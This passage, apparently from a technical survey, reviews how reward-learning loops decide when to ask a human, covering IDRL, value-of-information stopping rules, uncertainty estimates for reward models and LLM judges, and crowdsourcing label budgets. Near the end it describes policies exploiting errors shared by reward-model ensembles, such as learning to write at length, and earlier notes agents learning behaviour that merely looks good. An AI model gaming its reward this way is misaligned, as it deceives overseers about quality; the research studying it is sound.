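Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by how much the answers would reveal about which behavior is best. In their opening example, a robot collects food for a person on a small grid and can take only four steps. It knows that more food is always better, but not how much the person likes each of the four foods. Only two routes could be the best one. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs ratings only for the apple and the corn, whereas a method that tries to learn the whole reward would ask about all four.

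Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) finds such questions automatically:

1. It keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards, draws several rewards from it, and trains a policy on each. These are the plausible best policies.
2. It picks the two policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, for which it is most uncertain about the difference in total reward, $G(\pi_1) - G(\pi_2)$.
3. It asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference.
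4. It updates the distribution with the answer and repeats.

Lindner and colleagues use the difference in total reward, not just the identity of the best policy, because finding the best policy matters little if all the candidates perform about equally well.

The clearest results come from two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions, the researchers measured how far each robot fell short of one trained on the true reward:

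| Way of choosing questions | Shortfall, swimming robot | Shortfall, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the whole reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| IDRL | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Ordinary information gain did no better than random questions here. It spread its questions along the entire corridor, while IDRL concentrated on the places its current policies visited. IDRL's advantage in the swimming task came from learning the parts of the reward that affected the policy, not from learning a more accurate reward overall.

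IDRL's advantage was smaller or absent in other experiments. In a driving simulator, it only slightly outperformed ordinary information gain. The researchers then tested a neural-network version on eight standard control tasks, with 1,400 comparisons each. It learned faster on average and did clearly better on Hopper, but worse than random questions on HalfCheetah. In all these experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered the questions, so the results don't show how well IDRL works when a tired or inconsistent person answers.

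IDRL also chooses which question to ask without establishing whether it is worth asking. It stops after a fixed number of questions or when it meets a convergence test that the designer supplies. Its measure of uncertainty can't fill this gap, because it ignores how far ahead one policy already is. In the versions that Lindner and colleagues implemented, beliefs about the difference follow a normal distribution, and step 2 looks only at its spread. Let $m$ be the leading policy's expected advantage and $s$ the standard deviation. The most that any answer could be worth in choosing between the two policies is then

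$$\text{EVPI} = s\,\varphi(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve and $\Phi$ the area to the left of a point under it. With an expected advantage of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, a perfect answer is worth about 2. With an advantage of 30 and the same standard deviation, it is worth about 0.004. Step 2 treats the two pairs alike. A designer who already has the candidate policies can calculate this figure cheaply and compare it with the cost of interrupting someone.

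### A stopping rule and its test on simulated users

Bıyık and colleagues do put a cost into the choice. Each question gets a cost $c(Q)$, which could represent the time it takes to answer or the number of similar questions the person has already seen. The robot looks for the question that maximises

$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) - c(Q)$$

and stops asking when even the best question gives a negative result. They prove that this is the optimal time to stop if the aim is to maximise total information minus total cost.

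The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that several questions together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if asked now. So if no single question provides enough information to justify its cost, no list of questions does either. The proof doesn't carry over to the value of a decision, which lacks this property, as the example of two people who are each right 70% of the time shows. The proof also assumes that the list of questions is fixed. But an unexpected answer can make a follow-up question far more informative than anything the robot could have asked before, and a rule that evaluates only the next question doesn't account for that.

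The researchers tested the rule on four simulated tasks with simulated users. Their cost function gave a question a lower cost when its two options differed mainly in one feature, and it included a constant that set the general cost of asking. They tuned the constant on 100 simulated users, using the point where the learned reward stopped getting closer to the true one, and tested the rule on 100 others. In all four tasks, the rule stopped the questions close to the point where total information minus cost was highest.

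That is good evidence that the theorem's guarantee holds for the rule, but weaker evidence that a designer could use the rule, because tuning it required the true reward, which a real loop doesn't have. The same paper includes studies with groups of 12 and 15 real people, but they answered a fixed number of questions, and nobody tested whether the rule would have stopped the questions at a time that suited them.

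The hardest part is putting a value on the time a question takes. According to another Linköping University lecture, value and cost can be compared only when both are in the same unit. Here the gain is measured in bits and the cost in minutes of someone's time. A practical compromise is to rank the candidate questions by information gain, which needs no payoffs, and then calculate the EVSI for the top few before interrupting anyone. The payoffs will be rough, but the designer can at least argue about them, whereas few people have an opinion on how many minutes a bit is worth.

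### What a guaranteed number of questions assumes

Could a designer avoid the calculation by working out in advance how many questions will be enough? Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, prove a result of this kind. Their agent first explores without any reward. It then picks a set of situations and actions, sends them to a person in one batch, and asks whether each action is good or bad. With high probability, the answers are enough to find a nearly optimal policy, and the number of questions grows no faster than

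$$\frac{H \cdot \dim(\mathcal{F})^2}{\Delta^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\dim(\mathcal{F})$ measures the complexity of the patterns that the person's answers might follow. $\Delta$ is the margin by which the person beats a coin toss in the hardest case. Someone who is always right at least 80% of the time has a margin of 0.3.

The number of questions doesn't depend on how complicated the environment's dynamics are or how close to optimal the policy has to be. Greater precision requires more exploration by the agent, which computers can do. In a small simulation, the method needed about 70 questions to reach a given accuracy, while a version that did not choose its questions needed about 200.

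The guarantee depends on three assumptions: the true reward is binary, the person's pattern of answers belongs to a family the designer specified in advance, and the environment either has few enough states to list or has a restricted linear form. At least the last assumption will usually fail for a loop that trains language models or humanoid robots.

The margin matters most in practice. If the person's accuracy in the hardest case falls from 80% to 60%, the margin $\Delta$ falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the bound grows ninefold. If people split evenly, as they might between a faster runner and a steadier one, the margin is zero and no number of questions is enough. Kong and Yang also define the correct label as the one the person gives more than half the time. A person who consistently approves of behaviour that only looks good satisfies every condition of the theorem, and the agent will learn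 to produce that behaviour.

### Waiting, interruption and wasted training

The delay in getting a person's answer often matters more than the minutes they spend on it. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs*, on chemical toxicity testing, accounts for both the price of a test and how long it takes, and defines a separate value for a perfect answer that arrives immediately. Delay matters in that setting because people may remain exposed to the chemical while the test runs. While a reward loop waits for an answer, its computers either sit idle or train on a reward that may be wrong.

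In the earlier example, the loop has a 70% belief in A and the person is right 80% of the time. If the reply takes ten hours and each hour of machine time costs 1 on the same scale as the payoffs, leaving the machines idle costs 10, which cancels the answer's entire value. If the loop trains on A in the meantime, it wastes those hours only when the person says B, which happens 38% of the time. The expected waste is then 3.8, so the question is still worth asking. Pausing makes sense mainly when other work can use the machines.

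The same answer is also worth more before training than after. Suppose a full training run costs 20. Before the run, the answer is worth 10, since the loop will do one run either way. Once it has trained on A, switching to B requires another run, so the answer is worth only 2.4. But a person can often judge a reward better after seeing the behaviour it produces. For an answer after the run to be worth 10, the person would have to be right 87% of the time. If watching the trained agent raises their accuracy above that level, it is better to wait. A short trial run may offer most of the benefit for much less than 20.

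Each interruption takes a fixed amount of time on top of the answers, because the person has to stop other work, recall what the loop is doing and later return to that work. If that takes 15 minutes and each answer takes two, one question takes 17 minutes, but ten questions in one sitting take 35, or three and a half each. A rule that weighs the value of the best single question against the full 17 minutes may never interrupt, even when ten questions together would be well worth 35 minutes. The loop should therefore apply the rule to the whole batch, although it then can't use the first answer to choose the second question.

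Choosing good questions also takes computing time. When Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people train a real robot arm using an older selection method, each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and several people complained about the wait. IDRL needed about 40 hours for each corridor experiment, compared with two or three for the simpler methods. Training the candidate policies only once, at the start, cut the time to between 10 and 20 hours, but IDRL then beat the simpler methods by much less. Using 40 hours of computing to save a few dozen ratings is worthwhile if each rating requires an hour of a specialist's time, but not if it takes a minute.

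### When the loop's beliefs are wrong

The main objection to this method is that the loop calculates the value of a question from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. The more overconfident the loop is, the less reason it has to ask. Suppose it is 95% sure of A, but in cases like this one A is the right choice only 60% of the time. Training on A is worth 60 on average, while following a person who is right 80% of the time is worth 80. The person's answer is therefore worth 20, but the loop calculates its value as zero.

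Making the loop ask wouldn't be enough by itself, because if the person said B, the loop would lower its probability for A from 95% to 83% and still train on A. The answer has to change both the loop's probabilities for A and B and its estimate of how reliable those probabilities are.

One reply is to replace the single belief with a range. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, works out how to do this when the evidence allows more than one probability distribution, for example when two defensible reviews of it disagree. The analyst calculates the value of information under every distribution the evidence allows and reports the lowest and highest values. The question is worth asking under all of them if the lowest value exceeds the cost, and under none if the highest falls short.

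If the loop's belief in A could be anywhere from 60% to 95%, an answer from the person who is right 80% of the time is worth between 0 and 20. The loop therefore has no grounds for treating the question as worthless. But if asking costs 5, the range doesn't settle whether to ask, because that depends on which belief is right.

For that, the loop needs a rule for acting on a range. Iskandar's main example is Γ-maximin, a cautious rule that rates each option by its worst expected payoff. Training on A guarantees an expected payoff of only 60, and following the person's answer guarantees 80, so the answer is worth 20 and the loop should ask.

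The rule can be too cautious. If the range runs from 30% to 95%, the guaranteed payoff without asking falls to 30 and the answer's value under the rule rises to 50, even though no single belief in that range makes the answer worth more than 30. Iskandar shows that the cautious value can exceed every ordinary value, and warns that the rule is conservative when the range is broad. A reward loop using it would interrupt people more often than any particular belief could justify.

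A wider range also can't include a possibility that nobody thought of. If the designer would reject both A and B, the loop can't discover this by estimating which of the two is right, or by asking a question that offers only those two options. IDRL has a similar limitation. Its robot never asks about the cherry because the set-up guarantees that more food is better. If the person were allergic to cherries, that would be the most important question on the grid. Adding "neither" as a possible answer helps in the case of A and B, provided the loop gives it some probability from the start.

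The other reply is to send a few randomly chosen decisions to a person, regardless of the calculated value of asking. The person's answers show whether the loop's stated confidence is justified, as long as someone allows for the person's own mistakes. If A is right 95% of the time, a person who is right 80% of the time should agree with the loop in about 77% of the checks. If they agree in only 56%, A is right about 60% of the time. The loop can then replace 95% with 60% in the same formula, which gives the next question a value of 20.

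## Asking when the reward model or judge is uncertain

The value of a question depends on how likely the loop is to be wrong without the answer. The loop therefore needs an uncertainty measure it can compute for every comparison, so that it could send the most uncertain ones to a person. This should at least work better than sending comparisons at random, but several popular measures have failed to do so.

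### Five measures and what they cost

The loop can estimate a reward model's uncertainty from its score margin, the spread of scores across an ensemble, and the input's distance from the training data. For a judge, it can use the variation in verdicts across repeated calls and the judge's stated confidence.

| Measure | Extra cost | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score margin: the gap between the two outputs' scores | None | Close calls | Whether ignorance or disagreement is the cause |
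| Ensemble spread: how far several reward models differ on the same pair | From a few per cent more parameters to several full models | Pairs that the training data leave open | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Distance from the training data | One extra pass through the data, then little per pair | Unfamiliar pairs | Mistakes on familiar-looking pairs |
| Variation across repeated calls | One judge call per repeat | Unstable answers | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
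| Stated confidence: the judge's rating of its own certainty | A few words of output | Varies from judge to judge | Often the judge's actual errors |

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested margin and spread on human comparisons of text summaries. At each step, their program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label for the one with the smallest margin or the widest spread, depending on the rule. After 4,096 labels, neither rule had produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice. Gleave and Irving suspect that the margin rule picked many pairs on which people disagree, where a single label is close to random.

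To find out why spread failed, they replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose probabilities they knew exactly, and checked whether spread was widest where the ensemble was most wrong. The rank correlation between spread and error was at most 0.36, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. They attribute this to the members being too alike, since each started as a copy of the same pretrained language model.

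A later result is much more favourable. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) gave one reward model 100 small extra output layers, which added less than 5% to its parameters. For each prompt, the language model wrote 16 responses, and the program requested a label for the pair on which the 100 layers' predictions varied most. The language model trained this way with fewer than 20,000 labels did as well as one trained conventionally with 200,000.

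Part of the difference may be that 16 responses make 120 possible pairs, so the program could put together an informative comparison, while Gleave and Irving could only pick from existing ones. Spread doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Asghari and colleagues also updated the reward model and the policy continually as labels arrived, which helped even when they chose the pairs at random. They simulated the human with a larger reward model trained on human feedback.

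*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including ensembles and a distance formula, and none was consistently best. The underlying model's size and whether it had already been trained on preferences mattered more than the method.

### Why a single output's score is a poor guide

Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so measuring an ensemble's uncertainty one output at a time can be misleading. Suppose one reward model scores a pair of responses 2 and 1, and another scores them 12 and 11. The models make the same prediction about the pair, but their scores for the first response differ by 10, which makes the ensemble look very uncertain.

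Two reward models can score the same response differently and still fit the comparisons equally well, if their scores differ by the same amount for every response to a given prompt. That amount can vary from prompt to prompt, and more comparisons won't remove the discrepancy. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that the uncertainty of a single score is not well defined when the training data consist only of comparisons. Ratings on a fixed scale would determine the scores, but they are harder to collect.

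A designer can avoid this problem by measuring the spread of the predicted probability for the pair, as Gleave and Irving do, and also Asghari and colleagues. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty during training that pulls all scores towards zero, so that the scores from different ensemble members can't drift apart without reason. Xu and colleagues instead train a pairwise model, which reads both responses together and outputs one number for the difference between them. That number has no free constant, so its uncertainty is well defined, but the pairwise model needs more computation. To score four responses to a prompt, it runs 12 times, once for each ordered pair, while an ordinary reward model runs four times.

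### Passing uncertain pairs to a stronger model

A loop can respond to uncertainty without asking a human. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) filters out cases where its reward models are uncertain. Other methods, described in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), lower the reward instead, for example by subtracting a multiple of the variance across an ensemble of reward models. Both approaches keep the policy away from doubtful outputs. But when a behaviour is new to the reward model, they treat it the same way whether it is good or bad.

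Xu and colleagues use uncertainty to decide when to call a better evaluator. Their cheap evaluator is a pairwise model built on Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained on 6,766 human comparisons. The better one is DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before giving a verdict. No person answers any of the questions. For each pair, the system works as follows:

1. The pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses, and converts them into a list of numbers, $\phi$, that represents the pair. From this list it computes a raw score difference, $g$.
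2. A formula measures how unfamiliar the pair is:

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

3. The system divides $g$ by $u$, which moves the prediction towards 50% for unfamiliar pairs.
4. If $u$ is above a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the two responses and its verdict replaces the prediction. A verdict of a tie counts as 50%.

$\Sigma$ is a matrix that the researchers compute once from the training pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. In directions with many training pairs, $\Sigma$ is small and $u$ stays close to 1. A raw difference of 2 gives a prediction of 88% for a familiar pair, but 81% when $u$ is 1.4. The measure doesn't depend on how close the call is, so a pair on which people are evenly split doesn't trigger the judge if it resembles the training data. This is intentional, because a second opinion can't settle a real split.

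The researchers compared this rule with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs to DeepSeek-R1, using two benchmarks on which the better response is known. RM-Bench is the harder of the two because it pairs good content in a plain style with subtly wrong content in an attractive style.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to the judge | Accuracy, sent by uncertainty | Accuracy, sent at random |
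|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| | All | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| | All | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RM-Bench, sending a random 44% of the pairs to the judge gave about 45% of the improvement available from judging every pair, while sending the most uncertain 44% gave 69%. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, took longer on uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took somewhat more time with uncertainty routing. On RewardBench, uncertainty routing reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, and random routing reached 89.1% in 541. This 1.5-point advantage at equal time is smaller than the gap at equal calls.

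The threshold missed some of the pairwise model's mistakes. On the RM-Bench pairs where style is most misleading, the pairwise model alone was right 44.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Routing 44% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised that to 65.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 alone reached 78.9%. The pairwise model was evidently wrong about many pairs that appeared similar to its training data.

Xu and colleagues then trained a language model with these verdicts as its reward, and compared the results on three tests of open-ended questions.

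| Training signal | Pairs sent to the judge | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Pairwise model alone | 0 | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Routing by uncertainty | 21,363 (18.3%) | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Routing at random | 20,474 (17.5%) | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

These gains are modest. The pairwise model alone produced most of the improvement, and on MT-Bench a run that sent only 6.4% of pairs to the judge, chosen at random, also scored 7.71. The benchmark results are stronger evidence that the measure identifies the right pairs.

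A loop that asks a person couldn't ask for this many comparisons. Gleave and Irving assume that each human comparison of summaries takes five minutes. At that rate, 21,363 comparisons would take one person about 45 working weeks. A person could answer only a small fraction of them, so the threshold for asking would have to be much higher, and setting it is a separate problem.

The gain from routing also depended on the kind of question. On RM-Bench, routing raised accuracy by 24 points in both maths and coding, where DeepSeek-R1 is strong and answers are either right or wrong. In chat, where more depends on taste, it raised accuracy by six points. A loop should keep people for questions that depend more on taste, where this experiment provides the weakest evidence. Xu and colleagues mention sending the most uncertain cases to human annotators only as future work.

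They also never trained the pairwise model on the judge's verdicts, so it stayed just as uncertain about similar pairs later on. That is tolerable when a machine answers, but each human label should go into the training data, or the loop will keep asking people much the same questions.

### Separating ignorance from disagreement

A distance measure tries to isolate epistemic uncertainty by looking only at familiarity. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, published in September, estimates both kinds of uncertainty and shows that they add up to the total:

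$$H(m) = E\left[H(p)\right] + I(y;p)$$

$p$ is the true split of opinion among the people whose views matter, for example 60% for one runner and 40% for the other. The loop can't observe $p$ directly, so it keeps a probability distribution over its possible values, with mean $m$. The entropy of that mean, $H(m)$, is the total uncertainty about what the next person would say. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if $p$ were known. The second is the epistemic part, the information gain about $p$ from one more label, $y$.

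To calculate these two parts, Lail treats the judge's prediction as equivalent to some number of human labels and adds the real labels to it. A regression on labels already collected estimates how many labels the prediction is worth. It can use the item's similarity to labelled items, how much the judge's answer varies, and the judge's stated confidence. A formula then gives both parts without further judge calls.

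If the judge predicts an even split between the faster runner and the steadier one, and its prediction carries as much weight as five labels, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, of which 0.87 is aleatoric and 0.13 epistemic. If 20 people then give their opinions and split ten to ten, the total is still 1 bit, but the epistemic part falls to 0.03. A trigger that uses total uncertainty would send this pair to a person again, even though little is left to learn from another answer.

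Lail tested the method on ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had said whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-5.6-terra, the judge, predicted how the 100 would split. The method also received between zero and ten of the human labels for each pair. Lail then used each asking rule to choose a tenth of the pairs, added more of the existing human labels for those pairs, and measured how much closer the estimates came to the true splits.

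| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

The disagreements come from real people, although nobody answered questions live. Asking about the pairs with the highest total uncertainty was no better than asking at random. Ranking pairs by epistemic uncertainty instead removed 83% more error (15.0) with the same number of labels, but that result comes from an exploratory comparison of seven rules. The closely related score that Lail had planned to use removed 12.7, and its advantage over total uncertainty could have been due to chance.

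Asking about the pair with the fewest labels, a rule that needs no model, did about as well. This is because the regression estimated that the judge's predictions were equally trustworthy on nearly every pair, each worth about five human labels. The pairs therefore differed in epistemic uncertainty mainly because some had more human labels than others, which the simpler rule already takes into account. Lail says the experiment tested only this part of the method on real data.

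The designer of a loop with a partly labelled set of comparisons should therefore try counting first. But counting can't rank the new outputs from each round of training, because none of them have labels. For those, the designer could count labels by type of task, or use a measure of familiarity like the one Xu and colleagues built. No experiment described here has tested that combination with people answering.

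### Why stated confidence failed

Lail's other experiment used simulated dice, so the true answer was known exactly. Each of the 500 three-sided dice had its own bias and a written description that revealed anything from nothing to almost everything about it. The judge predicted how often each side would come up and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The error of a prediction can range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst).

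| What the description revealed | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Only that the die was weighted | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 (the paper gives both) | 59.1 |
| Almost everything | 0.007 | 14.8 |

Asking about the least confident cases first would mean starting with dice for which the judge's only information was that they were weighted, which is sensible. Next would be the dice whose bias the judge had predicted almost perfectly, and last would be those it had no information about. Over all 500 dice, errors were slightly larger when confidence was higher, and asking about low-confidence dice did no better than asking at random.

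One likely explanation is that the judge was rating its answer, not its knowledge of the die. Given an empty description, it predicted equal chances for the three sides. No better prediction was possible, so high confidence is defensible even though the die may be heavily loaded. Once the description mentioned a weight, the error hardly changed but confidence fell sharply, presumably because the text revealed that information was missing. This doesn't explain the 14.8 for dice the judge understood almost completely.

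Repeating the question wouldn't have exposed the problem. When Lail worded it three different ways, the predictions for the dice with no description agreed to within about 0.0002 but were wrong by 0.53. The judge was consistent because it used the same default every time.

The result comes from one judge and one style of prompt, and another model's stated confidence may be more accurate. Stated confidence can also be useful after correction. In a simulation where confidence was highest for the worst predictions, Lail's regression learned to treat higher confidence as a sign of a worse prediction. A loop should not rely on stated confidence without labels to check it against.

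### When people really disagree

High aleatoric uncertainty also calls for a question, but a different kind. More labels won't settle an even split between the faster runner and the steadier one, so somebody has to decide whose view counts. The reward could follow the majority, give extra weight to the people who will use the robot, or set a minimum steadiness and reward speed once that minimum is met. The loop should ask whoever is responsible for the system once and store the answer as a rule for all similar cases.

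Before raising a split to that level, it is worth checking whether people really disagree. People also give different answers because they were careless or had no clear preference. Lail points out that one label from each person can't distinguish this from a real difference of opinion. The designer can tell them apart by asking a few of the same people again. If those who preferred the faster runner make the same choice, the split reflects what they value. If many change their answers, the two runners are about equally good, or the video was too short to tell.

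### Whether the estimates survive training

All of these measures describe a scorer on a given set of outputs, and training changes the outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, stresses that accuracy on the original comparisons then guarantees little. The same is true of an uncertainty measure that a designer has checked only on those comparisons.

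A process reward model scores a partly finished solution by the chance that the policy will complete it correctly, so the correct score can change when the policy does. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) divides the model's error into two kinds, one from gaps in what the model has learned and one from changes in the policy since the model was trained. If the old policy would correctly finish a half-written proof 80% of the time and the new one 30%, a score of 0.8 is now wrong, even if the proof resembles the training data. An uncertainty estimate fitted to the old policy accounts only for the first kind of error.

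Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) provide the most direct measurements in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, a company paper from November. Their judge reads a solution to a maths problem and outputs a probability that the final answer is correct. They adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze the judge and used it as the reward for training a small language model. The problems had known answers, so they could check the judge on all 25,600 solutions that this model wrote during training.

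The judge's probabilities differed from the true success rates by 0.074 on average, about half the error of a judge on the same underlying model that used ordinary next-word probabilities. The gap stayed stable through 100 training steps. The researchers then trained on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed. On these, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

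Harder problems were enough to make the judge overconfident. The policy had not learned to fool it, since the share of wrong answers that passed as correct stayed at 9–10%. The judge still ranked answers well, scoring a correct one above a wrong one 89% of the time. Overconfidence would therefore do less harm to a loop that asks a human about a fixed number of the most doubtful cases than to one that asks whenever a probability crosses a set threshold, or one that puts the probability into a value-of-information formula.

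Agnihotri and Kapoor propose readjusting the judge with about a hundred labels from the new kind of problem. They haven't tried this during training, but on a fixed set of coding answers it cut the error from 0.142 to 0.090. Their tests cover a small policy, short training runs and answers that a program can check. The evidence from other papers is weaker. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that its estimates may become less reliable under severe shifts during training, and *RewardUQ* tested none of its methods in a training loop.

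Ensemble spread also misses errors that all the reward models share. Training can exploit these errors because it pushes the policy toward high scores, including mistaken ones. If every model overrates long answers by the same amount, they agree about those answers, so the spread is small and the policy learns to write at length without setting off the trigger. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal such an error, because the scores would be the same if long answers really were that much better. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases.

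They also put an upper bound on how much the winning score can overstate quality when a system keeps the best-scoring of $K$ answers. Apart from a fixed offset, the bound grows with $\sqrt{\log K}$, so going from two candidates to 32 makes the growing part about 2.2 times as large. In a small experiment with three policies, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found in *Pessimism's Paradox* that the policies whose outputs lay closer to the reward models' training data had wider ensemble spread, so distance from the training data and ensemble spread can give opposite indications of uncertainty.

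Asghari and colleagues took a more practical approach and kept the uncertainty estimates current. After every batch of 64 comparisons, they updated the reward model and its 100 extra layers, always using responses from the current policy. This requires a steady supply of new labels, which are much easier to get from a simulator than from a person.

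## Asking when judges disagree, and when agreement misleads

A loop can also look for doubtful cases by collecting several verdicts on each case and asking a person when the verdicts differ. This needs no access to a model's internals, and extra verdicts from a language model cost little. Crowdsourcing researchers, who recruit large numbers of people to label data, faced a similar problem long before language models could judge. Their workers made mistakes and every label cost money, so a program had to decide when to buy another.

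### Stopping rules from crowdsourcing

The usual starting point is a method that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, which estimates the correct labels and each annotator's accuracy when neither is known. It takes the majority label as a first guess for every item and works out how often each annotator confuses one label with another. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

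The result is a weighted vote. On a yes-or-no question, an annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the better annotator outvotes five of the weaker ones combined. The method supplies probabilities that can be used in a separate rule for deciding whether to buy more labels. Without such a rule, it saves no labels. It also assumes that, among items with the same true label, one annotator's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

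*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) shows why the next label should not simply go to the item with the most disagreement. Suppose annotators are right 60% of the time. An item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels is then practically certain to be positive, because that is the split a positive item would be expected to produce, yet a rule that follows disagreement keeps requesting labels for it. The same rule never returns to an item whose first three labels agree, although three matching labels from these annotators are right only 77% of the time. In the paper's test, the rule eventually did worse than giving every item the same number of labels.

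Their alternative calculates the probability that the majority would change sides if labels kept coming in. After two positive labels and one negative, that probability is 31%. After three positives it is 6%, and after 600 positives and 400 negatives it is practically zero. The best version combined this figure with the uncertainty of a model trained on the labels. Across 12 datasets with simulated annotators who were right 60% of the time, the trained models averaged 79.5% accuracy, against 73.7% when the same number of labels was spread evenly across items. The method doesn't specify when to stop collecting labels. The simulated annotators also erred independently, whereas Sheng and colleagues expected real ones to make correlated mistakes.

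*Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2010) treats stopping as one of the planner's decisions. The planner, TurKontrol, manages jobs in which some workers improve a piece of work and others vote on whether the new version is better. At each step it compares the expected payoffs of buying another vote, buying another improvement and submitting the work, and it stops when submitting has the highest. Because the planner never observes quality directly and has to act on probabilities, *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2013) models the job as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical form for such problems.

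TurKontrol achieved much higher payoffs than common fixed policies, but the 2010 paper did not show that it worked with a real crowd. A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, used data from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to learn the planner's settings. In a later talk, *Planning to Control Crowd-Sourced Workflows*, Weld (2015) said that organising such work automatically saves 30–85% of the labour.

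### When Galaxy Zoo needed another volunteer

Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, applied the value of information to Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers sort pictures of galaxies and other objects into six classes. Their system buys another vote as long as

$$\text{VOI} = V_{\text{hire}} - V_{\text{stop}} > 0$$

$V_{\text{stop}}$ is the expected payoff from announcing the most likely answer now. $V_{\text{hire}}$ is the expected payoff from getting at least one more vote before stopping, minus the cost of the votes.

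Calculating $V_{\text{hire}}$ is hard because one vote rarely changes the system's answer. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes would not change it. A calculation that looks only a few votes ahead therefore shows no value in continuing. Similarly, a loop that evaluates questions one at a time can reject two that would be worth asking together. Kamar and colleagues instead simulated 2,000 complete sequences of future votes before each decision. The more successful version used hindsight to pick the best stopping point in each sequence. This overstates the value of continuing, because a real system must decide before it receives the remaining votes, but when votes were cheap it beat a version that understated the value.

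The researchers tested the rule by replaying 44,350 votes that volunteers had already cast on 1,000 objects. The rule reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and with 47% it was as accurate as using them all. When votes were expensive, no rule did better than using software's prediction from the picture alone.

The system could also label a picture "undecidable" if fewer than 80% of the volunteers would ever agree on it, and so stop collecting votes. A reward loop needs a similar option for comparisons that people will never settle. But the study defined the correct class as the one that at least 80% of the same volunteers chose, so it measured how few votes a program needs to predict the crowd's eventual verdict. If most volunteers misread one kind of galaxy in the same way, the system would reach the wrong class sooner and be scored as correct. This probably did little harm in astronomy,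 where experts agreed with the crowd's verdicts more than 90% of the time. The system also learned from more than 600,000 earlier galaxies, and a new reward loop won't have that much data.

### How consistent language-model judges are

Using disagreement as a trigger for asking a human requires an estimate of how much of it is noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a comparison differed from its majority verdict. But about a third of the comparisons produced the same verdict every time, while in 28%, more than 20% of the verdicts went against the majority. An average of 11 verdicts was needed for their majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

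The two judges' majority verdicts agreed on 76% of the comparisons. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.51. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases Yagubyan tried.

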